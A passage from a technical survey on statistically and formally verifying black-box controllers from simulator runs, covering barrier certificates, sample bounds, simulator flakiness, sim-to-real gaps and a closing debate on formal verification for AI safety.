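5. If the tube avoids all unsafe states, report that the set is safe. If it partly overlaps them, split the set and repeat.

With K = 1.2 and γ = 0.3, for instance, distances grow by a factor of at most 5.4 in five seconds, so trajectories that start within 0.5 metres of the centre stay within 2.7 metres of the central trajectory. With γ = 2, the factor would be about 26,000. Fan and colleagues found that rates of 2 or more make the tubes very conservative, so their method can also divide the run into shorter intervals with separate rates.

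Their guarantee for the line is statistical. They state that with (1/ε)·ln(1/δ) independent samples, the line fails on less than a share ε of the samples' distribution, with confidence 1 − δ. For ε = 5 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, this gives 60 samples. But the proof treats the line as fixed in advance, while the linear program fits it to the same samples. The scenario approach, a branch of optimisation theory, accounts for the two fitted numbers and requires 93 samples. With 60, it can only limit the risk that the line fails on more than 5 per cent of the distribution to 19 per cent. The samples also have to be independent, and many pairs formed from the same 20 trajectories are not.

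Fan and colleagues tested the fitted bounds on every pair among 1,000 new trajectories. With more than 10 training trajectories, the bounds held at 96 per cent of the points, and with more than 20 they held at over 99.9 per cent. DryVR then verified scenarios such as overtaking and merging in less than four minutes each on a laptop. The theorem behind a "safe" verdict requires the bound to hold for all pairs at all times, which no number of test trajectories can confirm.

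### Barrier certificates

Lipschitz limits on whole runs become very large over long horizons. A barrier certificate avoids this by reducing safety to a condition on a single time step. It is a function B that assigns a number to every state and separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. For a closed loop without randomness, where F takes each state to the next, it is enough that:

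- B(x) ≤ 0 at every initial state;
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state;
- B(F(x)) ≤ B(x) at every state in the region under study, which the system must not be able to leave unnoticed.

A trajectory starts with B at or below zero, and no step can raise B, so the trajectory never reaches an unsafe state, where B is positive. For the car that brakes at 6 m/s², B can be v²/12 − g, the stopping distance minus the gap to the obstacle. Braking shortens both distances by the same amount, so B stays constant. B is at most −2 at the start and would be positive if the car had passed the obstacle.

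The proof covers unlimited time, but the third condition has to hold at every state the system might pass through, usually a much larger set than X₀. The proof also requires finding B, and for nonlinear systems a failed search for a certificate does not show whether the system is safe (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026, *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*).

When the equations are known, researchers can use simulations to find a candidate certificate and a solver to check it. Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018) did this in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* for a car that a neural network steered along a straight path. They fitted a quadratic function to simulated trajectories by linear programming, then used the solver dReal to search the whole region for a state where the function fails to decrease. They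 ran a new simulation from each such state and refitted the function until dReal proved that no more existed.

The car had two state variables, its distance from the path and its angle to the path. Verification took 55 seconds on average for a controller with 10 neurons and 153 seconds for one with 1,000, although one with 300 took more than 12 minutes. *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) trained the controller and the certificate together and also checked the result with a solver. In both cases the solver needs the car's equations and the controller's weights. The simulations only help to find B, so the proof does not depend on how many there were.

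### Checking a certificate with runs alone

An evaluator of a black-box controller can compute B but not F. A simulator that can start from any state returns F(x) only at the states the evaluator tries, so a further argument has to cover the rest. Samari and colleagues sort such arguments into those that use statistics, those that use Lipschitz constants, and those that use known structure in the system.

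Strong and colleagues use a Lipschitz constant to extend a certificate's condition from sampled states to every state in between. They divide the state space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, with a sampled state at each corner. The certificate is linear on each piece, which makes it equivalent to a ReLU network. At each corner, the certificate's value after one step must satisfy the limit with a margin of b·L·c, where b bounds the slope of the certificate, L is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics and c is the size of the piece. The guarantee is deterministic, but they demonstrated it only on systems with two state variables. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* also relies on Lipschitz constants, and the number of independent samples it needs grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

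When a system has known structure, a handful of trajectories can be enough. *Trajectory-based Safety of Monotone Systems* (2026) builds certificates for systems that preserve order, meaning that a state that starts above another stays above it, and one of its examples uses two trajectories. In the braking car example, if the evaluator knew that a longer gap and a lower speed never reduce the score, one safe run from 50 metres at 24 m/s would prove the whole range safe. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) uses a single trajectory in place of a model of a partly unknown system, and a solver then checks the certificate. The certificate's value may rise for a few steps as long as it is no higher k steps later, which makes a certificate easier to find. A learned controller may not preserve order or have any other convenient structure, so the evaluator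 would have to justify any such assumption separately.

Other results give probabilistic guarantees. Lavaei (2025), in *Data-Driven Stochastic Control*, allows process noise with any distribution and uses trajectories whose successive states depend on one another, which the usual sampling bounds exclude. The method gives a probability of safety with a stated confidence level. Binny and colleagues checked their certificates on random states with conformal prediction, because Lipschitz arguments need dense grids and solvers do not scale to deep networks.

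A condition that holds at 99 per cent of states does not guarantee that 99 per cent of trajectories are safe. A trajectory visits many states, and the remaining 1 per cent could form a narrow strip that most trajectories cross. If B can rise there, most may leave the certified region. An evaluator who wants a probability for trajectories should therefore sample whole runs rather than individual states.

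A certificate can also be checked during operation, when only the states near the current one matter. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) compare the number of grid points needed for a system with Lipschitz constant L and required precision c. A grid over the whole state space takes about (L/c)^d points, where d is the number of state variables, while a grid along one trajectory takes only about L/c. For L/c = 10 and ten state variables, that is ten billion points against ten. Their monitor encloses the states the system could enter in the near future, checks the certificate there, and can trigger a fail-safe if the check fails. It needs a reliable enclosure of the system's next movements, but not the controller.

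*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that works even when the dynamics and the disturbance distribution are unknown. The monitor tests the certificate against the trajectories the system actually follows and limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. The absence of an alarm does not prove that the certificate is correct.

### Small missed probability, large missed region

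A reachable set estimated from runs can contain nearly all trajectories and still be far from where the rest go. Suppose a robot stays in one room from most starts but enters a second room from one start in a thousand. An estimate that covers only the first room misses 0.1 per cent of the probability, but the missed region may be ten metres away. If people work in the second room, that distance matters more than the probability.

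Liu and colleagues (July 2026) therefore measure accuracy by the Hausdorff distance. Two sets are within Hausdorff distance r of each other if every point of each set lies within r of some point of the other. They ask how many random runs it takes for an estimate to come within r of the true reachable set at time T.

The answer depends on three assumptions. The set of initial states must have no thin spikes, since random runs would rarely start in them. Its sampling density must be at least a fixed fraction ρ of the uniform density. The system's velocity must have a Lipschitz constant L (here for the motion, not the score), so distances between trajectories grow by a factor of at most e^(LT).

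For a system with n state variables, write R for the radius of a ball with the same volume as the set of initial states. With probability at least 1 − δ, the recorded endpoints come within r of every reachable state if the number of runs is at least

(4ⁿ/ρ) · (e^(LT)·R/r)ⁿ · [ln(8ⁿ·(e^(LT)·R/r)ⁿ) + ln(1/δ)].

The proof traces each small region of the reachable set back to the initial states. If a trajectory is at the centre of a ball of radius r at time T, every trajectory that started within e^(−LT)·r of it is also in the ball at that time. The assumptions on the shape and the density give a minimum probability of sampling one of those starts, so enough random runs will hit every ball in a covering of the reachable set. Every reachable state is then close to any estimate that contains all the endpoints. The estimate could still extend too far beyond the reachable set, so the full Hausdorff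 bound needs a separate limit on that excess.

The lower bound applies to every method of estimation. If the number of independent runs is below

(1/2ⁿ⁺¹) · (e^(LT)·R/r)ⁿ · ln(1/(2δ)),

there is a system that meets the assumptions and on which the method misses by more than r with probability above δ. The theorem requires δ to be below one half and r to be small enough relative to the size and smoothness of the initial set.

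The table gives both bounds for uniform sampling, a 5 per cent risk, an accuracy of a tenth of R, and distances that can grow by a factor of e:

| State variables | Too few for any method, in the worst case | Enough to come within r of every reachable state |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 212 | 163,000 |
| 10 | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | 1.3 × 10²² |
| 47 | 2 × 10⁵³ | 1.3 × 10⁹⁸ |

Apart from logarithms, both bounds grow as (e^(LT)/r)ⁿ. The gap between them also grows with n, so they are much more useful for estimating how fast the required number of runs rises than for predicting that number for a particular system. In this example, doubling the time horizon multiplies the lower bound by 7 for two state variables and by 22,000 for ten.

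### Two systems that produce the same records

The proof of the lower bound resembles the comparison of the two braking controllers that differ only in a narrow band of speeds. Liu and colleagues take two balls of initial states, each with a small spherical hole in a different place. In both systems, all states move away from the centre and distances grow by a factor of exactly e^(LT).

Each hole's radius grows from slightly above 2e^(−LT)·r to slightly above 2r. The centre of one system's hole is reachable in the other system, so the two reachable sets are more than 2r apart, and no estimate can be within r of both.

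Only a run that starts inside the other system's hole can tell the two apart. If h is the initial radius of the holes, such a start has probability (h/R)ⁿ. With N independent runs, the chance that none of them distinguishes the systems is

[1 − (h/R)ⁿ]ᴺ.

When this happens, the records could have come from either system, so the method has to guess. On at least one of the two systems, it fails with at least half the probability of this happening. Keeping the failure probability below δ requires the number of runs in the lower bound. That number rises steeply with n because the share of the volume inside a small hole scales with the nth power of the hole's width.

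The factor e^(nLT) is a worst case, because the proof uses a system that expands equally in all directions. A controller that pulls trajectories together can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Liu and colleagues note that the local expansion of volume is a better guide for a particular system.

The sampling distribution can matter just as much. In one experiment with two state variables, Liu and colleagues kept the initial set and the dynamics fixed but changed how often runs started near the edge of the set. After a million runs, one estimator had an average error of 0.007 under uniform sampling. Its error was 0.18 when the sampling density fell to zero at the edge, in proportion to the fourth power of the distance from it. An evaluator who draws initial states from ordinary operation faces the same difficulty, because extreme conditions are rare there.

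### Targeted sampling on robot arms

The lower bound applies only to independent samples. An evaluator who chooses each run based on earlier results might do better, and Liu and colleagues tested this experimentally. They simulated arms with two, three and four links for one second. Each joint has an angle and a velocity, so the arms have four, six and eight state variables.

The targeted method starts with random initial states, then repeatedly shifts them to move their endpoints away from those already found. The shifts use gradients, which a sealed simulator would not supply directly. Both methods used the same number of runs and estimated the reachable set by the convex hull of the endpoints, the smallest convex set that contains them all.

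The error fell more slowly as the number of joints rose, with or without targeting. The slopes that Liu and colleagues fitted imply that halving the error multiplies the number of runs by these factors:

| State variables | Uniform sampling | Targeted sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 7 |
| 6 | 27 | 13 |
| 8 | 65 | 23 |

At 3,000 runs, targeting reduced the error by 39 per cent for the two-link arm, 36 per cent for the three-link arm and 31 per cent for the four-link arm. With ten or fewer runs, it helped little on the larger arms and was sometimes slightly worse than uniform sampling, because it concentrated on a few extreme directions. The error grew slowly with the time horizon because the controller limited how far the trajectories spread.

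These results are evidence that targeting helps and that verification still gets harder as dimension grows, but they come from one family of robots and one targeting method. Another method might scale better on systems with useful structure. But when only a Lipschitz constant is known, the covering argument shows that a guarantee on the score requires 5^d runs in the worst case under any selection rule.

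### Dividing the runs

The table shows one reasonable way to use 1,000 runs on the braking car and 10,000 on a robot whose initial state has 47 components. The final row assumes that the slope limits are known. It uses the looser pair from the braking example for the car, and L = 5 with scores just above 0.5 for the robot.

| Use | Car | Robot | What the runs establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random runs for training | 200 | 4,000 | No guarantee |
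| Chosen runs for training | 200 | 1,000 | Any failure disproves safety for every initial state |
| Fresh runs for calibration | 600 | 5,000 | If none fails, a failure probability of at most 0.5% for the car and 0.06% for the robot |
| Extra runs to cover the range | 31 | 7 × 10³² | Safety for every initial state |

The bounds in the third row hold with 95 per cent confidence for starts from the sampled distribution. One failure among the car's 600 fresh runs would raise the car's bound to 0.8 per cent. If 3 per cent of starts may come from anywhere else in the range, the bounds when no run fails become 3.5 per cent for the car and 3.1 per cent for the robot.

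The same fresh runs can calibrate the surrogate. If the evaluator takes the surrogate's second largest error on these runs as the error limit, that limit holds for at least 99 per cent of new starts for the car and 99.9 per cent for the robot, again with 95 per cent confidence. An evaluator who relies on both the failure count and the error limit has to add their 5 per cent risks of being wrong, which leaves 90 per cent confidence that both hold.

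The covering runs are well worth making for the car if the slope limits have a sound basis. The robot would need far too many, since its 10,000 runs would cover only about one part in 7 × 10²⁸ of the range. Full coverage would become feasible only if the evaluator could show that most of the 47 components hardly affect the score. If only three mattered, about 125 runs would be enough.

If the evaluator skipped training and used only fresh runs, the bound with no failures would be 0.3 per cent for the car and 0.03 per cent for the robot. Training a surrogate therefore makes the bound up to twice as large.

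## What must be true of the simulator

Every bound so far describes simulated runs. To apply one to a vehicle on the road, the evaluator has to assume that the simulator works as intended and that its results resemble what will happen in deployment.

### Five assumptions about the software

A seed is the number that starts a simulator's random-number generator. Two runs with the same seed and the same initial state should be identical.

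| Assumption | What fails if it is false |
|---|---|
| The simulator can start from any chosen initial state | Covering proofs have holes, and active learning cannot reach some states. Bounds from random runs hold only for the starts that the simulator actually produced. |
| The same seed reproduces the same run | The evaluator cannot replay a failure. One safe run no longer shows that its initial state is safe, so covering proofs fail. Bounds from random runs survive. |
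| Randomness is independent from run to run | Failure counts, the lowest observed score and conformal prediction lose their stated confidence. |
| The simulated controller is the one that will be deployed | Every guarantee fails, and a failure found in simulation may not exist in the deployed controller. |
| The simulator computes the score correctly | Every bound on the score fails. A reachable set survives if the recorded trajectories are right, because it does not use the score. |

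A small scripting mistake can break the independence assumption. Suppose a controller fails whenever the simulated camera drops a frame at a bad moment, which happens with 2 per cent of seeds. If the evaluator makes 299 runs with a fresh seed for each, the chance that all of them pass is 0.24 per cent. If a script reuses one seed for all 299 runs, the chance is 98 per cent.

The deployed controller can differ from the simulated one after a routine update. In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling*, the study of a car's brakes, the researchers doubled one gain in the pressure controller. The measured brake pressure then rose faster than their model of the old system allowed, and for about a fifth of a second it lay partly outside the predicted range. Even a controller with unchanged weights may behave differently on a slower computer. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with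 Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) list fluctuations in a neural controller's computing time among the reasons one of their robots behaved differently in repeated runs.

Errors in the score are harder to notice, because the surrogate learns them and the verifier then proves a valid bound on the incorrect score. For example, *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin) reports that version 0.9.15 of CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, has a known fault in its collision detection.

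### Identical inputs, different results

Several teams have measured how often simulators fail to reproduce a run. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) tested five combinations of a driving system and a simulator. Between 1 and 74 per cent of tests passed in some reruns and failed in others, depending on the combination and the requirement. In one CARLA test, two runs started from the same scene, but the car avoided a bicycle in the first and hit it in the second. They found between 12 and 888 more failures when they kept the worst result of several reruns instead of relying on a single run.

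Osikowicz and colleagues ran 220 standard CARLA scenarios ten times each with the same driving system. In 96 of them (43.6 per cent), the number of safety violations changed between runs, and 46 of those produced at least three different outcomes. Collisions with other vehicles were among the least repeatable results. The recorded data differed between runs in all 220 scenarios, and in 217 the difference appeared within the first three sensor observations. This suggests that the differences come from how the simulator sets up the scene, so an evaluator cannot be sure that a run began in exactly the state requested.

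Such variation is avoidable. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios changed their outcome. The driving system and scenarios also differed, so the gap between the two figures cannot be attributed to the simulators alone. Game engines run many tasks in parallel, and the order in which they finish can change the result. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that CARLA runs vary under identical conditions, and recommends controlling every source of randomness and the scheduling of the simulator's tasks.

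The controller itself can also be random. Valle and colleagues studied a lift-dispatching system that assigns lifts by randomised search, and a robot arm whose neural network turns random noise into movements. Both controllers will still be random in deployment, so an evaluator who fixes the seed tests only one of the many ways the controller may act.

A failure count can still be used when results are random, provided the results are independent and deployment has the same randomness. Noise from task scheduling does not reliably meet either condition. It can depend on how busy the computer is, which may affect many runs at once, and it has no equivalent on a real road. In one rerun that Amini and colleagues describe, the car left the road for no apparent reason, crossed a car park and hit a building. Counting that run as a failure may attribute a simulator fault to the controller, but discarding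 it requires a judgement that the failure-free formula does not allow for.

Covering proofs depend more heavily on each initial state having only one score. Covering the braking car's whole range took 31 extra runs under that assumption. If the score can vary, a safe run shows only that the car can stop from that state. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability at a single state is at most 5 per cent, the evaluator needs 59 safe runs from it. Doing this for all 31 states takes 1,829 runs and still doesn't prove that any of them is safe.

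### Different starts and wrong physics

A simulator that reproduces every run exactly can still be inaccurate. In an example from *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), the same lane-keeping controller drove the same road in three simulators. It failed in Donkey and BeamNG but passed in Udacity, so at least one of these results would be wrong for a real car on that road.

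Deployment can differ from simulation in two ways. The machine may start from different initial states, or it may respond differently when started from the same ones. Dutta and colleagues use a family of distributions in which a share of the starts may come from anywhere. This allows only for different starts, because every member of the family uses the same simulated physics.

The braking car shows that a guarantee that holds in the simulator can fail on the road. In the simulator the car brakes at 6 m/s² and stops in time from every start in its range, so its failure probability is zero under every distribution of those starts. This is the strongest possible family guarantee. On a wet road the car might manage only 4 m/s². With the same controller and the same starts, it then needs v²/8 metres to stop instead of v²/12, and collides in 6.1 per cent of uniformly drawn starts.

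### Robust conformal prediction

Robust conformal prediction allows for both differences at once by assuming that the distribution of outcomes in deployment lies within a stated distance τ of the simulated one. Hashemi and colleagues use it to extend their reachable sets from the simulator to the real system. They measure the distance by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. A τ of 0.03 means that no event's probability differs by more than 3 percentage points between the simulator and deployment.

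The correction follows directly from this definition. Let R be the surrogate's error on a run and q the limit from the calibration runs.

1. If R ≤ q has probability c in the simulator, it has probability at least c − τ in deployment.
2. The evaluator wants this to be at least 1 − ε.
3. Calibration must therefore aim for c = 1 − ε + τ.

With ε = 0.05 and τ = 0.03, the evaluator has to calibrate at the 98 per cent level to get 95 per cent coverage in deployment. The rank of q is then ⌈0.98(m + 1)⌉. This rank can't exceed the number of calibration runs, m, so the evaluator needs at least 49 runs, compared with 19 without the correction. (Hashemi and colleagues state a slightly stricter condition, which gives 50 runs instead of 20.) For 95 per cent confidence in the particular limit computed, the minimum rises from 59 runs to 149.

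If τ is 0.05 or more, the required level reaches 100 per cent and no number of calibration runs gives a finite limit. The assumption then allows 5 per cent of real runs to be of a kind the simulator never produces, and the surrogate's error on those runs could be any size.

The same reasoning applies to a failure count. If 299 failure-free simulated runs put an upper bound of 1 per cent on the failure probability in simulation, and τ is 0.03, the upper bound in deployment is 4 per cent. More simulated runs cannot bring the deployment bound below 3 per cent.

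Hashemi and colleagues tested the correction on the two simulated systems from their other experiments. They played the part of the real world with a second simulation that had more random noise:

| System | Noise variance in "deployment" | Assumed τ | Measured distance | Target coverage | Coverage with the correction | Coverage without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 1.8 times | 0.15 | 0.14 | 80% | 88.6% | 70.9% |
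| Quadcopter | 2.2 times | 0.25 | 0.24 | 70% | 80.5% | 49.6% |
| Oscillator | 1.9 times | 0.225 | 0.21 | 77% | 95.9% | 55.7% |

Coverage is the share of runs with R ≤ q. Without the correction, it missed the target every time. The quadcopter's final reachable set was still loose enough to contain every test trajectory with or without the correction, but the oscillator's uncorrected set contained only 56.5 per cent of the test trajectories.

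The tests also show how quickly the allowance lowers the targets. Roughly doubling the noise variance moved the distributions 14 to 24 percentage points apart, so the targets had to fall to between 70 and 80 per cent, which few people would accept for a car.

Total variation can also exaggerate small errors in the simulator's physics. Suppose a real car brakes at 5.99 m/s² and the simulated car at 6, with no noise in either. Their stopping distances differ by at most 8 centimetres, but no trajectory is possible in both, so the total variation between the two distributions of trajectories is 1, the maximum. The method partly avoids this problem because it needs τ only for the distribution of the error R, and the total variation for R is never larger than for the trajectories. But if the surrogate reproduced the simulator perfectly, R would be zero in every simulated run and above zero in every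 real one, so the total variation would still be 1.

### Why τ requires real data

Hashemi and colleagues checked τ by comparing 300,000 trajectories from the simulator and its noisier copy. They could do this only because their "real" system was another simulation. They note that τ is usually unknown in practice and suggest estimating it from data.

Those data cannot come from the simulator alone. The simulator models a dry road, so it returns the same runs whether the real road is dry or wet. Any procedure that uses only those runs must therefore give the same τ for both roads, and a small τ would be wrong for the wet road.

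Real runs can reveal a difference from the simulator, but showing that τ is small takes many of them. Suppose that 3 per cent of real runs involve something the simulator never produces, such as a wheel locking on ice. The chance of seeing no such event in n real runs is 0.97ⁿ, which first falls below 5 per cent at 99 runs. Showing that τ is small takes more runs than this, because total variation covers every possible event, not just one the evaluator thought to look for.

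If an evaluator has made 99 real runs without a failure, the failure-free formula gives a failure probability of at most 3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, without τ or a simulator. A τ established by real runs alone is therefore of little use for bounding the overall failure rate. It is more useful when the same measurement supports many later controllers or requirements, provided that a new controller does not take the machine into conditions where the simulator is less accurate.

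### Measuring the gap one step at a time

Akella and colleagues, who build an allowance for inaccuracy into their simulator, reduce the cost of real data by measuring short movements instead of whole runs. A very simple model, with only a position and a heading, served as the simulator for both their four-legged robot and their wheeled robots, which drive in the Robotarium, a remotely accessible laboratory at Georgia Tech. The procedure has four steps:

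1. Drive the real robot to a random position and give it a random command.
2. Compare where it is one model time step later with the model's prediction.
3. Repeat this N times and take the largest discrepancy as the size of the gap.
4. Add a random disturbance of up to that size to every step of the simulation, and test controllers in the result.

The same formula applies to the largest of N discrepancies as to the lowest of N scores. For the wheeled robots, the largest discrepancy in 600 measurements was 0.198, in a combined measure of position and heading. With 95 per cent confidence, at least 99.5 per cent of further measurements would be smaller, and the full set of 2,400 measurements was consistent with this. For the four-legged robot, the corresponding figure from 100 measurements was 97 per cent.

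The team then looked for controllers that passed 300 simulated runs with the disturbance added, which gives a success probability of at least 99 per cent in that simulator. They put one controller on each machine without further tuning. The wheeled robots completed all 40 randomised tests, avoiding fixed and moving obstacles, and the four-legged robot completed all 10 of its own.

These results are encouraging, but at 95 per cent confidence the hardware tests alone are consistent with a failure probability of up to 7.2 per cent for the wheeled robots and 25.9 per cent for the four-legged robot. The 99 per cent figure applies to the simulator, and the measured gap does not extend it to the hardware. If steps are independent, a discrepancy that exceeds the limit in 0.5 per cent of steps will exceed it at least once in 63 per cent of 200-step runs. A controller may also operate mostly in states,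 and with commands, for which the model is less accurate than average. A bound for complete runs would require measurements of complete runs under that controller.

### Models that contain every recorded behaviour

The brake study uses real data in another way, to set how much uncertainty to add to a model. On a test bench, the researchers recorded eight hard stops from 100 km/h under different conditions, some with a wet or corroded disc. They fitted a physical model to six of the recordings and added just enough uncertainty for its predicted ranges to contain all six. The ranges also contained the other two recordings, which the researchers had not used to build the model.

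The method comes with a formula for the probability that a new test stays inside the predicted ranges. On average over sets of recordings, it is at least

1 − (number of fitted uncertainty parameters)/(number of tests + 1).

With six parameters and six tests, the guaranteed coverage is 1 − 6/7, or about 14 per cent. A guarantee of 95 per cent would take 119 tests. The researchers say that useful coverage would need many more tests and more varied brake commands, since all eight stops used the same command. The formula also requires the new test to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, and no longer applies once the controller changes.

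After doubling the controller's gain, the team recorded one stop with the new software and widened the model's uncertainty to cover it. This raised the allowance for brake torque from 0.27 to 0.73. One recording is enough to correct a model that has visibly failed, but it gives almost no statistical assurance that the model will cover the next stop.

Engineers can model the parts of a machine separately. The researchers prove that if each part's model contains that part's behaviour, the joined models contain the behaviour of the whole machine, including any feedback between parts. A supplier could therefore provide a model of a sealed component before anyone has built the complete vehicle, though the predictions would be wider.

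### A few real trials and many simulated ones

Recent methods for testing robots keep the simulator but correct its average result with real trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) calls its version SureSim and bases it on prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique for combining a few true measurements with many predictions. The evaluator draws test conditions at random, tries n of them both on the real robot and in simulation, and runs a further N only in simulation. The estimate of real performance is

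(average of the N simulated results) + (average of real minus simulated results over the n pairs).

Suppose a robot succeeds in 94 per cent of 1,000 simulated trials. In 50 paired trials, the simulated robot succeeds 48 times and the real one 45 times, and in the three trials where the outcomes differ, only the simulated robot succeeds. The correction is −6 percentage points, so the estimated real success rate is 88 per cent. Its standard error is about 3.4 points, compared with 4.2 points from the 50 real trials alone. Using the simulator reduces the standard error by as much as running roughly 26 additional real trials would.

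The gain depends on whether the simulator and the robot succeed and fail on the *same* trials. If they often disagree, the correction is noisy and the combined estimate can be less precise than one from the real trials alone, but it is still correct on average. The method therefore assumes much less than robust conformal prediction, which requires someone to state a τ.

A safety case needs a confidence interval as well as an estimate. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) computes one interval for the correction and another for the simulated average, then adds them. It assigns about nine tenths of the permitted risk of error to the correction, where data are scarce. The result is valid for any number of trials if the test conditions are independent draws from one distribution. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) constructs intervals that remain valid whenever the evaluator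 decides to stop, so the evaluator can check the results after each expensive real trial and stop once the interval is narrow enough. Stopping this way would invalidate an ordinary failure count.

All three methods estimate average performance and cannot rule out rare failures. If 50 real trials all succeed, a failure that the simulator never reproduces could still occur in up to 5.8 per cent of real runs, at 95 per cent confidence, and running more simulated trials would not lower that figure.

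### What European vehicle rules require

As adopted in 2022, the European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, accept simulation as evidence but require a credibility assessment of the manufacturer's simulation tools. The assessment covers what the tools can do, how accurately they reproduce measured data, whether their data and algorithms are sound, who operates them and how, and whether they suit the conditions in which the vehicle will drive. Manufacturers must validate the tools against physical tests and describe the remaining uncertainty.

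These rules match the assumptions above fairly well, since they cover errors in both the software and the physics. Unlike the statistical methods, they take the accuracy threshold from the manufacturer's own analysis of the tool and its intended use, and they do not require a τ or a bound on the failure probability that carries over from simulation to the road. An evaluator who wants such a bound has to supply the argument separately.

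### Can a proof about a model support a claim about the world?

Researchers disagree about how far this kind of argument can go. The simplest case for it, given in the brake study, is that if a model's predicted behaviours include everything the real system can do, and none of them is unsafe, then the real system is safe. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues make the much more ambitious proposal that advanced AI systems should come with a world model, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the system against both. They want the world model to represent its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee does not depend on one exact description of the world.

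Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues against expecting strong guarantees of this kind. A proof is about symbols, and the models that connect those symbols to physical events are approximations. Dickson also doubts that anyone can collect data complete and accurate enough to model the most worrying threats, particularly those involving biology or human behaviour.

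Both sides accept the logic of the inference but disagree about its premise, that the model includes everything the real system can do. For the brakes, six recordings supported that premise with a guaranteed coverage of 14 per cent, and one software change made it false. A brake unit at least has few inputs, known physics and a test bench on which engineers can make another hundred stops. They have no comparable way to sample everything that might happen with a car among pedestrians or an AI system that acts through people.

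The critics are therefore right that a proof cannot make a safety claim more certain than the evidence for its model. But a proof does narrow down what the evidence has to show. The evaluator no longer has to test every requirement separately on the real machine, because a single premise supports all of them: that the machine's movements stay within the range the model predicts. Engineers can keep checking this premise after deployment by comparing each measured movement with that range. A movement outside it shows that the premise is false, possibly before anything unsafe has happened.
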